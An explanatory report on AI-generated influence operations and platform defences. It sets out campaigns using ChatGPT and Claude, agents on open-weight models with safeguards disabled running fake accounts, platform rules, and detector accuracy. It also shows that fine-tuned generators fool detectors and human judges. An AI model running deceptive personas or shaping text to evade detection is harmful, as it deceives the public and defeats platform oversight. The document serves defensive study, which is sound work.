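# Defending social platforms against opinion manipulation by AI-generated content: moderation, detection tools and their limits

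## How generated content is used to manipulate opinion, and where platforms can intervene

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, parties and hired firms ran such operations long before generative AI, and social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok gave them a cheap way to reach large audiences. Operators now routinely use generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video produced wholly or mostly by an AI model. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI shut down a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to promote invented journalists and run a sham think tank, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Platforms respond with rules on what accounts may do, software that looks for generated content or coordination, labels, limits on new accounts,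 and removals. How well each measure works depends on the type of deception.

Much of this manipulation is astroturfing, which means faking widespread support or opposition with accounts that pose as independent people. These accounts are called inauthentic because they mislead others about who runs them or why. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a simple example. Someone creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and has them all push the same political view over a week.

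Those accounts can mislead readers through the number of their posts, even if every post is true. For example, they might all complain that electricity bills have gone up in a town where bills have gone up. People judge how common an opinion is partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a hundred apparently unconnected complaints look like the experience of a hundred households, even though one client ordered them all. A fact-checker who reviewed the posts one at a time would find no errors.

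Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acts against networks that manipulate opinion mainly under its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which several accounts work together while deceiving others about who they are. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it removes these networks for the deception, whether their posts are true or false and whether they are foreign or domestic.

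### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) documents one such campaign. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it judged likely to come from China. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, since OpenAI does not offer its models in China. OpenAI believes the users belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. TechSpot reported that the activity ran from late 2025 to early 2026.

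The team mostly wanted short comments and pictures in English. In one case, it asked for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which an electricity grid operator pays generators in advance to have power available. The team gave ChatGPT reporting from a genuine regional newspaper and asked it to stress that data centres and AI were driving up demand, and that ordinary households would pay. It then posted the results on X through accounts that were probably inauthentic, next to links to real news stories on the subject. ChatGPT also tidied lists of usernames and links and edited the team's work reports, and the team asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

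To reach Americans, the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. To reach overseas Chinese, they posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. In those roles, they asked the model for messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer, now in America, to talk about the failures of US policy. When they asked for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, the model refused. One of the work reports described a plan to create Facebook personas with believable daily lives, build a following through lifestyle posts and commentary, and then have the personas interact with one another so that the engagement looked organic.

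OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. The same report exposed a sister campaign about tariffs, which OpenAI placed in the lowest category of the six-step Breakout Scale, used by investigators to grade how far an operation spreads. Operations in that category stay on one platform and show no breakout. Most of the tariff posts that OpenAI identified drew little or no visible engagement.

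The attribution needs some caution. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a stake in the debate it accuses others of manipulating, and independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). The dispute over power costs is real in any case, so a platform that tried to stop this campaign by suppressing complaints about data centres would mostly have silenced Americans worried about their bills.

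### What generation changes

The clearest change is that manipulation campaigns need less labour. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In a commercial network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, a single Claude account served roughly 70 fabricated news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The two figures can't be compared exactly, because the Russian total included memes and comments, but translation and rewriting on that scale used to need a staff.

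*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after its operators began using AI. Until September 2023 they copied articles from elsewhere almost word for word. On 20 September they switched to having an OpenAI model rewrite them. The researchers could date the switch because fragments of the operators' instructions to the model appeared by mistake in published stories. They collected the 22,889 articles posted between April and November of that year and found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times the earlier level. This comparison is cautious because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline.

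The researchers also reported a wider range of subjects. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics, then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the article belonging to a topic. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the text spreads over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles became more mixed, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics. The change in its sources is clearer. The operators had relied on a few hyperpartisan sites, and afterwards they could take mainstream reporting and have a language model add the slant.

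For defenders, the change in wording may matter more than either figure. A web search for a sentence from an old DC Weekly article led straight to the original. Searches for the rewritten sentences found nothing, although the researchers could often still match a story to its source by their shared facts, quotations and pictures. Defences that look for identical text become much less effective when each copy can be worded differently.

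Most recently, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (New York Times, September 2026) that groups in Iran, China and Israel had handed the running of fake accounts to agents, AI systems that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, according to US officials and security researchers. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. In most of these cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards. Anyone with the files can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, for instance to match a style of writing. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already raised the prospect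 of propagandists adapting models in this way.

The agents' role is less certain in the Iranian case than in one of the Israeli cases. The claim that software handled every stage of the Iranian operation relies on unnamed officials. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which posed as Americans in major cities, according to the fuller text of the Times report in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Meta's August report describes what appears to be the same network, with 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers. Its operators posted anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists and politicians. But Meta did not describe agents running the network, which two people could manage by hand, and wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic systems extensively at scale.

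In the Israeli case, the firm IntelEye has acknowledged using the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's national elections. Some of the accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek called this a safety experiment and conceded that the company should have told the platforms, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Meta says it detected and removed most of the accounts.

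### What it has not been shown to change

Researchers have much less evidence of effects on audiences. In 2023, many of them expected generative AI to make influence operations more convincing and harder to discover. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine cases for Graphika, a social network analysis company, and found that speed and scale had risen but quality had stayed low, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters, and articles that still contained the operators' prompts. Judging by public engagement figures, the operations seldom reached people outside their own networks. Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, accumulated 120 million views, but some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

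That finding has two limits. Graphika could study only operations that somebody had caught, and crude ones are easier to catch. Engagement is also an imperfect measure, especially for astroturfing, because it doesn't capture a reader who scrolls past forty similar comments and concludes that everyone is angry. Posts by CopyCop, a Russian operation in Graphika's sample, received minimal engagement, yet French authorities said the operation had very high visibility. Follower counts, by contrast, can overstate influence. The Record reported that about 41,000 accounts followed an earlier Iranian network on Instagram, but that real users barely interacted with it.

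Generated text can persuade people. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles by GPT-3, now a very old model, raised survey respondents' agreement with propaganda claims. Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with 880 American adults, using twenty articles on the war in Ukraine from the site DC Weekly, ten from before it switched to AI and ten from after. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's thesis. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers rated the site equally credible. After the switch, the operators published more than twice as much with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, though the study cannot rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

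Those respondents, however, read the articles because researchers put the text in front of them. An operator still has to find readers, however easy the text is to produce. Among the nine operations in Anthropic's report, the widest genuine reach came where state radio and television carried the material. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. If distribution is the main constraint on these operations, platforms are well placed to act because they control it.

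### Where a defender can step in

An operation passes through six points at which someone can obstruct it. They come in this order:

1. The model. A developer can train its model to refuse, and can ban customers who use it for an operation. Anthropic notes that it may see a campaign while the operators are still planning it, whereas a platform usually sees one only when posts are already circulating. Developers can also pass on what they learn: Meta found a Russian network behind a fictitious "International Burke Institute" after OpenAI shared information. None of this reaches an open-weight model on private hardware.

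2. Sign-up. The platform can ask for evidence that a person is behind an account, or make accounts expensive to create in bulk. In its work against fraud, Meta acted on about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing until they were old enough to look established.

3. Posting. Here the platform can cap how often an account posts, and can check material before anyone sees it. Meta says that its automated systems usually stop advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, at this stage.

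4. Ranking. The software that orders each user's feed largely determines how many people see a post, so a platform can show suspect posts to fewer people or ignore suspect engagement. Operators aim at this point too. In one Israeli network for hire, clusters of automated accounts wrote relevant, AI-generated comments under the main accounts' posts to push them into more feeds.

5. Labelling. A notice can tell users that content is generated or that an account is automated, while the post stays up. On a "Data Center Bandwagon" cartoon, an accurate label of the first kind would have revealed that a model drew it and nothing about who ordered it.

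6. Removal. The platform can take down a post, an account or a whole network. Operators often come back: Doppelganger's activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026 and resumed in March, aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta's own view is that disruption raises the cost of an operation and rarely ends it.

Checks at posting, many labels and some removals rely on a detector, a program that scores how likely a piece of content is to be AI-generated. Its true positive rate is the share of generated items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made items it flags. The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are generated. When generated posts are rare, even a detector that seldom errs can flag more human-written posts than generated ones.

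Even a correct AI-detection flag shows only that a post was made with AI. Many honest users draft their posts with AI, and influence operators can still pay people to write posts. Every influence network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, but Meta says it found them through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and links to one another.

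## Deciding what the rules forbid

A moderator, the person who decides whether a post or account breaks a platform's rules, needs a rule before any evidence is useful. Proof that a model drew a cartoon settles nothing on a platform that allows generated cartoons. A platform could act against an influence operation on any of four grounds:

- An AI model produced the content.
- The content is false.
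- The account deceives others about who runs it.
- Several accounts secretly coordinate.

The hundred fake citizens in Anthropic's example would break rules on deceptive accounts and on coordination even if their operator wrote every post by hand and every post were true.

### Generated content

To enforce a rule against AI-generated content, a platform needs evidence of how someone made a post. That evidence can be a detector's score, a watermark (a hidden signal that some AI tools place in their output) or the uploader's admission. The rule would have missed the Internet Research Agency in 2016, because its staff wrote their posts themselves.

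A ban on AI-generated posts would also catch much ordinary speech. In July 2026 Pangram, a company that makes detectors, flagged more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn as AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). That figure depends on the accuracy of Pangram's detector and leaves out short posts. Even if the true share were half as large, a ban would affect one long post in five, including posts by people who had used AI to translate their words or tidy their English.

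TikTok has a narrower rule. Its guidelines (TikTok, 2024) told users to label generated or edited media showing realistic scenes or people, using either TikTok's own AI label or a caption, watermark or sticker. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' terms. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* describes TikTok's difficulty deciding when to require a label. Because the rule covers only realistic media, it would not apply to the comic strips in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. It also relies on uploaders to label their own posts, which people running influence operations have little reason to do.

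### False content

To remove a post as false, a moderator has to establish what is true. This can be fairly easy for a fabricated recording, because the person shown can deny having spoken or somebody can find the original footage. A claim about why electricity prices rose is much harder to check, and experts may disagree about it. A rule against falsehood covers deception that needs no AI, such as presenting a genuine photograph of one war as a picture of another. But it misses astroturfing built on true statements, or on opinions that nobody can fact-check.

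TikTok bans misinformation whether or not it was made with AI, according to its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. Its current guidelines also forbid AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance.

X sets more conditions. *Authenticity* (2025), its main policy on manipulation, prohibits altered media if someone shares it as authentic, the alteration fundamentally changes its meaning, and it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. X may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether the media is misleading.

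Conditions like these leave room for satire, though moderators still have to recognise it. The Texas Tribune (2026) described two AI videos from the Texas primaries. One came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube parody channel that often shows public figures as children, and carried YouTube's notice for altered or synthetic content. In the other, Senator John Cornyn depicted his opponent Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", with no disclosure. Both videos exaggerate to make a point, and a fact-checker would struggle to mark either simply true or false; the clearest difference between them is disclosure.

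### Accounts that deceive about who runs them

In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm on X. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes one of its accounts, "Sue Williamson", which posed as an ordinary American with pro-Russian opinions. Under a rule against deceptive accounts, a moderator only has to show that the operators invented Williamson to hide their identity, and need not judge the opinions she posted. The evidence can come from sign-up details, connection records, or a tip from a government or an AI developer. Outsiders can see very little of it, so they can rarely check whether the platform got a case right.

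Such a rule has to allow pseudonyms. X does not require users to show their real names and lets them run pseudonymous accounts alongside a personal one. It forbids using a "manufactured identity" for disruptive or deceptive behaviour. A generated profile photo can count towards a violation, but only if its purpose is to deceive. The purpose matters because a dissident may use a generated face to avoid arrest, while an operator may use one to pass as a local voter, and the two profiles can look alike. The Regulatory Review notes that the US Constitution's First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech. The amendment restrains the government, and private platforms can require real names, but a platform that did so would silence many of the same speakers.

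X exempts parody accounts if they meet four conditions. They must carry a parody, commentary or fan label, use a different picture from their target's, and include a word such as "parody" both at the start of the account name and in the profile description. X also allows a social media manager to run accounts for a client. The rule does not cover real people who post under their own names but hide that somebody is paying them, because they are open about who runs the account.

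X allows automated accounts only if their developers switch on an "Automated" label, name the operator in the profile and link the bot to an account that a human manages. X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, require written approval before anyone runs a bot that writes replies with AI, and even an approved bot may not pose as a human. Bots may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly invited it, and only once per interaction. X bans automated likes and automated posts about trending topics.

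Under rules like these, a moderator can act on proof of undisclosed automation without determining the operator's motive. IntelEye's AI-run accounts in Israel would have broken several such rules on X.

### Accounts that secretly coordinate

A trade union that asks 5,000 members to post about a strike at noon can produce the same burst of similar messages as a bot farm. The union's members are real people who chose to take part, and nobody is hiding the union's role. Timing and shared wording are therefore reasons to investigate, but a moderator also needs evidence that one operator controls the accounts or that the participants are hiding their connection.

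X's policy makes roughly this distinction. It forbids an operator from using several accounts to post substantially similar material, push a hashtag or engage with the same posts. It also bans buying or trading likes, reposts and follows. The policy allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause, and one person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes. An organisation may also repeat a post across its accounts if it adapts the post into another language.

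X's separate spam rule makes the boundary less clear because it prohibits repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical text, which X calls "copypasta". A sincere union member could probably paste a prepared message once without breaking this rule, but not under twenty posts.

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour would not apply to the union, because its members don't deceive anyone about who they are. It also would not cover a single fake persona, however many followers it had, so a platform needs a separate rule for individual deceptive accounts.

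### Rules against low quality

Several platforms have recently introduced or clarified rules that sound like defences against manipulation but mainly cover dull or mass-produced content. In July 2025 YouTube (2025) renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content". The new name resembles Meta's term, but the policy covered mass-produced or repetitive videos on channels that earn money through YouTube, whether or not the creator was lying about who they were.

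In July 2026 YouTube divided its guidance into three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas on sensitive topics. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the rules had not changed. The category for AI personas comes closest to addressing manipulation, because it covers channels on which a generated character poses as a human expert on politics, health, law or finance. YouTube has a separate rule against creators who misrepresent themselves by inflating their views, likes or subscriber numbers.

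The main penalty under YouTube's policy is lost income, and the videos can stay up, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). YouTube has sometimes gone further, and in January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under the policy, as Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports. Losing advertising revenue hurts a business that makes videos for profit much more than an operation funded by a government or political client.

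LinkedIn often shows posts it considers "AI slop" (low-effort generated material) only to the author's direct contacts rather than deleting them, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. It targets posts that seem both AI-generated and thin on opinion. LinkedIn says it correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Decoder notes that it has not shown how often it wrongly tags legitimate posts. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how many ordinary users are losing readers.

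Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, also reported that users can now flag suspected slop and that LinkedIn has replaced its post-enhancement tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the writer's voice. The company had also blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments over the previous few months. Blocking them is closer to a defence against manipulation than the other two changes, since automated comments can fake public interest even when well written.

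Snapchat's rule depends more directly on how someone made a video. Snap announced in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) that it would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of public short videos. People can still upload them, but Snapchat won't show them to users who don't already follow the creator, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and carry a notice. Snap concedes that "no detection system is perfect".

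Rules on quality will probably reduce the reach of some influence operations, because many that Graphika reviewed were crude. These rules will do little against an operator who makes varied, polished videos while posing as a local resident, and they will demote honest people who write generic posts. The amount of slop a platform demotes therefore doesn't show how well it is countering manipulation.

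### Openly sponsored advertising in the 2026 midterms

Rules on deception are much weaker when a campaign uses generated content under its own name. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports, citing Poynter, that this total is more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon. The fake Talarico then delivered an invented monologue on God and gender (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

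The video appeared on Paxton's own X account, so nobody was lying about who ran the account. A campaign that openly buys advertising is not secretly coordinating either. A moderator therefore cannot act on false identity or secret coordination, the two grounds that work best against astroturfing.

A ban on generated content would cover the invented monologue, but would treat it the same way as an advertisement that used AI for a stock shot of a handshake. Because about 90% of the AI advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, the ban would also restrict one party far more than the other, whatever the platform intended.

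That leaves falsehood as a possible reason to forbid the video. Talarico never gave the speech, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something. Even so, the campaign could call the video satire and point to the crayon. Under X's policy, a moderator would have to decide whether Paxton had shared it as authentic and whether it could confuse enough people or do enough harm.

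Disclosure is a milder option, and about 30 states require some form of it. Among the AI advertisements that researchers found, the share with a disclaimer fell as the campaign went on. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project counted 33 AI advertisements, 48% of them with a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September, the total was 164 and the share was 31%, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October, 27% of 220 advertisements had a disclaimer.

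The true share may be lower still, because the researchers found advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers and so could more easily miss those without one. Disclosure may also help voters less than they would hope. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence even people who recognise an advertisement as AI-made.

### Matching the rule to a defence

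The choice of rule determines which tools a platform needs. A better detector, for example, cannot prove that two accounts share an operator.

| Ground for action | What a moderator must show | Defences that can supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | An AI model produced all or most of it | Detectors, watermarks, signed records of a file's origin, disclosure by the uploader |
| False content | The claim is untrue, or the event or speech never happened | Fact-checking, original recordings, testimony from the person depicted |
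| Deceptive account | The operator is using a false identity to mislead, or hiding automation | Human verification, sign-up and connection records, checks for automated activity |
| Secret coordination | Accounts that appear independent share an operator or conceal their connection | Analysis of timing, shared material and technical links across accounts |

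## Detecting machine-written posts

Researchers have built two main kinds of text detector. Statistical detectors use an existing language model to measure how predictable the wording is, while trained classifiers learn the difference from labelled examples of human and generated text. Watermarking works differently, because the model's developer has to add the watermark during generation. Both kinds of detector can be very accurate on essays and articles from ordinary chatbots. They are much less reliable on a single short post, especially one from a model fine-tuned to write like a social media user.

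### Statistical detectors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually one of the most probable. People choose words for what they want to say, so they use improbable ones more often. A statistical detector runs the text through a language model and checks how probable each token is.

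The simplest score is the average log-likelihood:

(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of token *xᵢ* given the tokens before it. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. A related score, log-rank, averages the logarithm of each token's rank in the model's list of candidates, where the most probable token has rank 1. For this score, a low average suggests machine writing.

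Both scores can misclassify machine-written text as human when its subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote, when prompted to, about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The detector has no access to the prompt, so the combination of words looks very improbable. A better score has to allow for how predictable any text on that subject could be.

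Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, do this by comparing the text with alternatives. At each position, their program draws other tokens that a model might have put there, while keeping the preceding text as it was. It repeats this 10,000 times by default and calculates the log-probability of every alternative version. The score is

*d* = (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the original text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities. The researchers call this a curvature test because generated text tends to sit near a peak of probability, where most substitutions make it less probable. In their tests, generated passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0.

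The test works best when it uses the model that wrote the text. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated text a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On news, stories and reference text from five older models, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.989 when it used the generating model and 0.968 when it used other models instead. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's service, it had an AUC of 0.934 using other models.

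Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, needs no access to the generating model. It uses two similar language models and divides one measure of surprise by another:

*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ*ᵢ* log *p*₁(*xᵢ*)

log X-PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ᵥ* *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)

*L* is the number of tokens, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities at each position. The top line, log-perplexity, measures how improbable the actual words are for the first model. The bottom line, log cross-perplexity, runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and measures how far the two models' predictions differ. An odd subject raises both, so much of its effect cancels out. The ratio therefore compares how far the writer strayed from one model's predictions with how far a second model does. A low ratio indicates machine-written text. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73,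 well under the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

Using two versions of the open-weight model Falcon, the detector Binoculars identified more than 90% of news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Anyone using it still has to set a threshold for flagging text, and a threshold that works for essays may not work for social media posts.

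### Trained classifiers

Most trained classifiers start from a language model that already represents text well, such as RoBERTa, and train it further on examples labeled as human or generated. The classifier learns whatever features separate the two sets, rather than features the developer chose. These might include sentence rhythm, heavy emoji use or an artifact of how the data was collected.

The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram are both trained classifiers. GPTZero's developers train it on large collections of human text and text from several models, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram's developers pair human samples with closely matching generated ones, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on subject matter. Both detectors need training examples from the generating model or one that writes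 similarly, but they don't need the generating model's probabilities.

Detectors work much better on social media posts when they have been trained on such posts. In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) tested 17 detectors on texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. People wrote about 58,000 of the 472,097 texts, and seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing the human posts three times. The seven detectors trained on part of this collection had AUCs between 0.954 and 0.977, while none of the ten existing detectors exceeded 0.76. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.742 and Binoculars 0.725, and three older classifiers did no better than guessing.

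Classifiers also worked to some extent in languages they were not trained on. Those trained only on English Telegram posts averaged 0.96 in English, 0.81 in Arabic and 0.73 in Chinese. When the researchers split the same number of posts between English, Spanish and Russian, the averages rose to 0.89 in Arabic and 0.86 in Chinese, while English fell by only 0.01. A platform with little labelled data in one language can therefore improve detection in it considerably by training on a mix of other languages.

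Classifiers trained on Discord posts averaged 0.82 on Twitter posts, while those trained on Telegram posts averaged 0.95. Macko and colleagues suggest that Telegram's wider range of lengths and styles may explain the difference. Gab posts were the hardest to classify, possibly because Gab users write more insults and hate speech than chatbots normally produce.

Detectors' high scores depend on the test posts resembling the training data. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the MultiSocial collection and obtained an AUC of 0.974 on posts from the same collection. The AUC fell to 0.700 on a new collection, in which two open-weight models imitated particular Reddit and Telegram users and joined real discussions. On posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts, it was 0.582, barely better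 than guessing.

Training on the imitations helped but did not solve the problem. The best classifier scored 0.969 on the researchers' own collection and 0.714 on the real Twitter accounts. Those accounts were relatively easy to detect, because the people who collected them had found them through posts that revealed they were AI.

### Why short posts are harder

Each token provides a little weak evidence, so a detector has less to work with in a short post. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how much this matters for scores that average over tokens. Suppose the value for each token averages *μ*₀ in human text and *μ*₁ in generated text, with standard deviations *σ*₀ and *σ*₁. Over *n* tokens, random variation in the average shrinks to *σ*/√(*ρn*). The factor *ρ*, between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that neighbouring tokens are related and so provide less evidence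 than independent ones would. The shortest text that gives the desired accuracy is

*n*\* = (1/*ρ*) × [(*z*₁₋*α* *σ*₀ + *z*₁₋*β* *σ*₁) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)]²

where *α* is the false positive rate that the defender will accept, 1 − *β* is the true positive rate they want, and the two *z* values are the matching points on a normal distribution. The gap between human and generated text, *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, is squared. If a new model writes enough like a person to halve the gap, the detector needs four times as much text, and no change of threshold can make up for that.

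Janga and Zhan then measured three statistical detectors on Wikipedia text, news and Amazon reviews, and allowed a false positive rate of 5%. This is the share of generated passages that two of the detectors caught:

| Length | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens | 36.3% | 59.1% |

A full tweet is about fifty tokens long, so even Binoculars would miss nearly four in five generated tweets at that setting. At ten tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged a smaller share of generated text than of human text. By the researchers' formula, it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of generated text.

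A detector's false positive rate at a given threshold also depends on the length of the text. Janga and Zhan set a threshold for each detector on 200-token passages, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then applied it to 10-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the short human passages, because its scores vary more when there are fewer tokens to average. Log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%. Short human passages were less predictable to the model overall, probably because it had so little context for predicting the next word, and this moved their scores away from the threshold. Janga and Zhan recommend setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths and having the tool return "not enough text" where it cannot catch a useful share of machine-written passages.

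Trained classifiers also lose accuracy on short text, though usually less than statistical detectors do. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best classifier had an AUC of 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier scored 0.874 on 25 characters of scientific writing and 0.999 on 200. However, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each length, and scientific prose varies much less than posts do. For *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), researchers cut student essays from about 300 words to under 50. RoBERTa held up better than the statistical detectors on the shortened essays, but its performance was still very limited.

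Including short texts in the training data can reduce false accusations against human writers. In a test on Kazakh text, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a classifier at its default setting wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training that included shorter texts cut the figure to 13.2%. Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought it down further to 1.3%, and the classifier then caught 67.3% of generated 50-word excerpts.

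### What happens when the generator is fine-tuned

An operator who wants convincing posts has no reason to use a chatbot's default style. In *When Detection Fails*, a study motivated by astroturfing, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested how this affects detection. They started with 11,000 human-written tweets from before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 topics: climate change, abortion, feminism, refugees and migrants, data privacy, COVID-19, the Women's March, MAGA, #MeToo, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They then used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and two from Meta's Llama family to generate 505,159 posts on the same topics.

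Some of these posts were paraphrases or variations of the human tweets. For the main comparison, the researchers extracted only the topic and opinion from each tweet and had a model write a new one. This kept the topics of the human and machine tweets similar, so a detector could not tell them apart by topic. They used both the standard models and versions they had fine-tuned on a separate set of tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. The researchers didn't otherwise try to avoid detection.

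The researchers tested the detectors under two conditions. Under ideal conditions, they trained a classifier on posts from the same model it had to detect, and statistical detectors used that model's probabilities where available. Under off-the-shelf conditions, they ran the detectors as supplied. Half the posts in these tests were written by humans, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The researchers also recruited 250 people to judge tweets. Some saw posts from standard GPT-4o, and others saw posts from the fine-tuned version.

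| Who or what judged the posts | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier, ideal conditions | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Binoculars, threshold set on similar posts | 65.0% | 49.1% |
| GPTZero, off the shelf | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, off the shelf | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human judges | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero probably scored only 49.4% on the test with the fine-tuned model because it missed machine-written posts. It is unlikely to have flagged human tweets at random, which would harm ordinary users if a platform relied on it. To score 94.5% on the other balanced test, it must have classified at least 89% of the human tweets correctly. If both tests used the same human tweets, as the design suggests, GPTZero caught no more than about one in ten of the fine-tuned model's posts.

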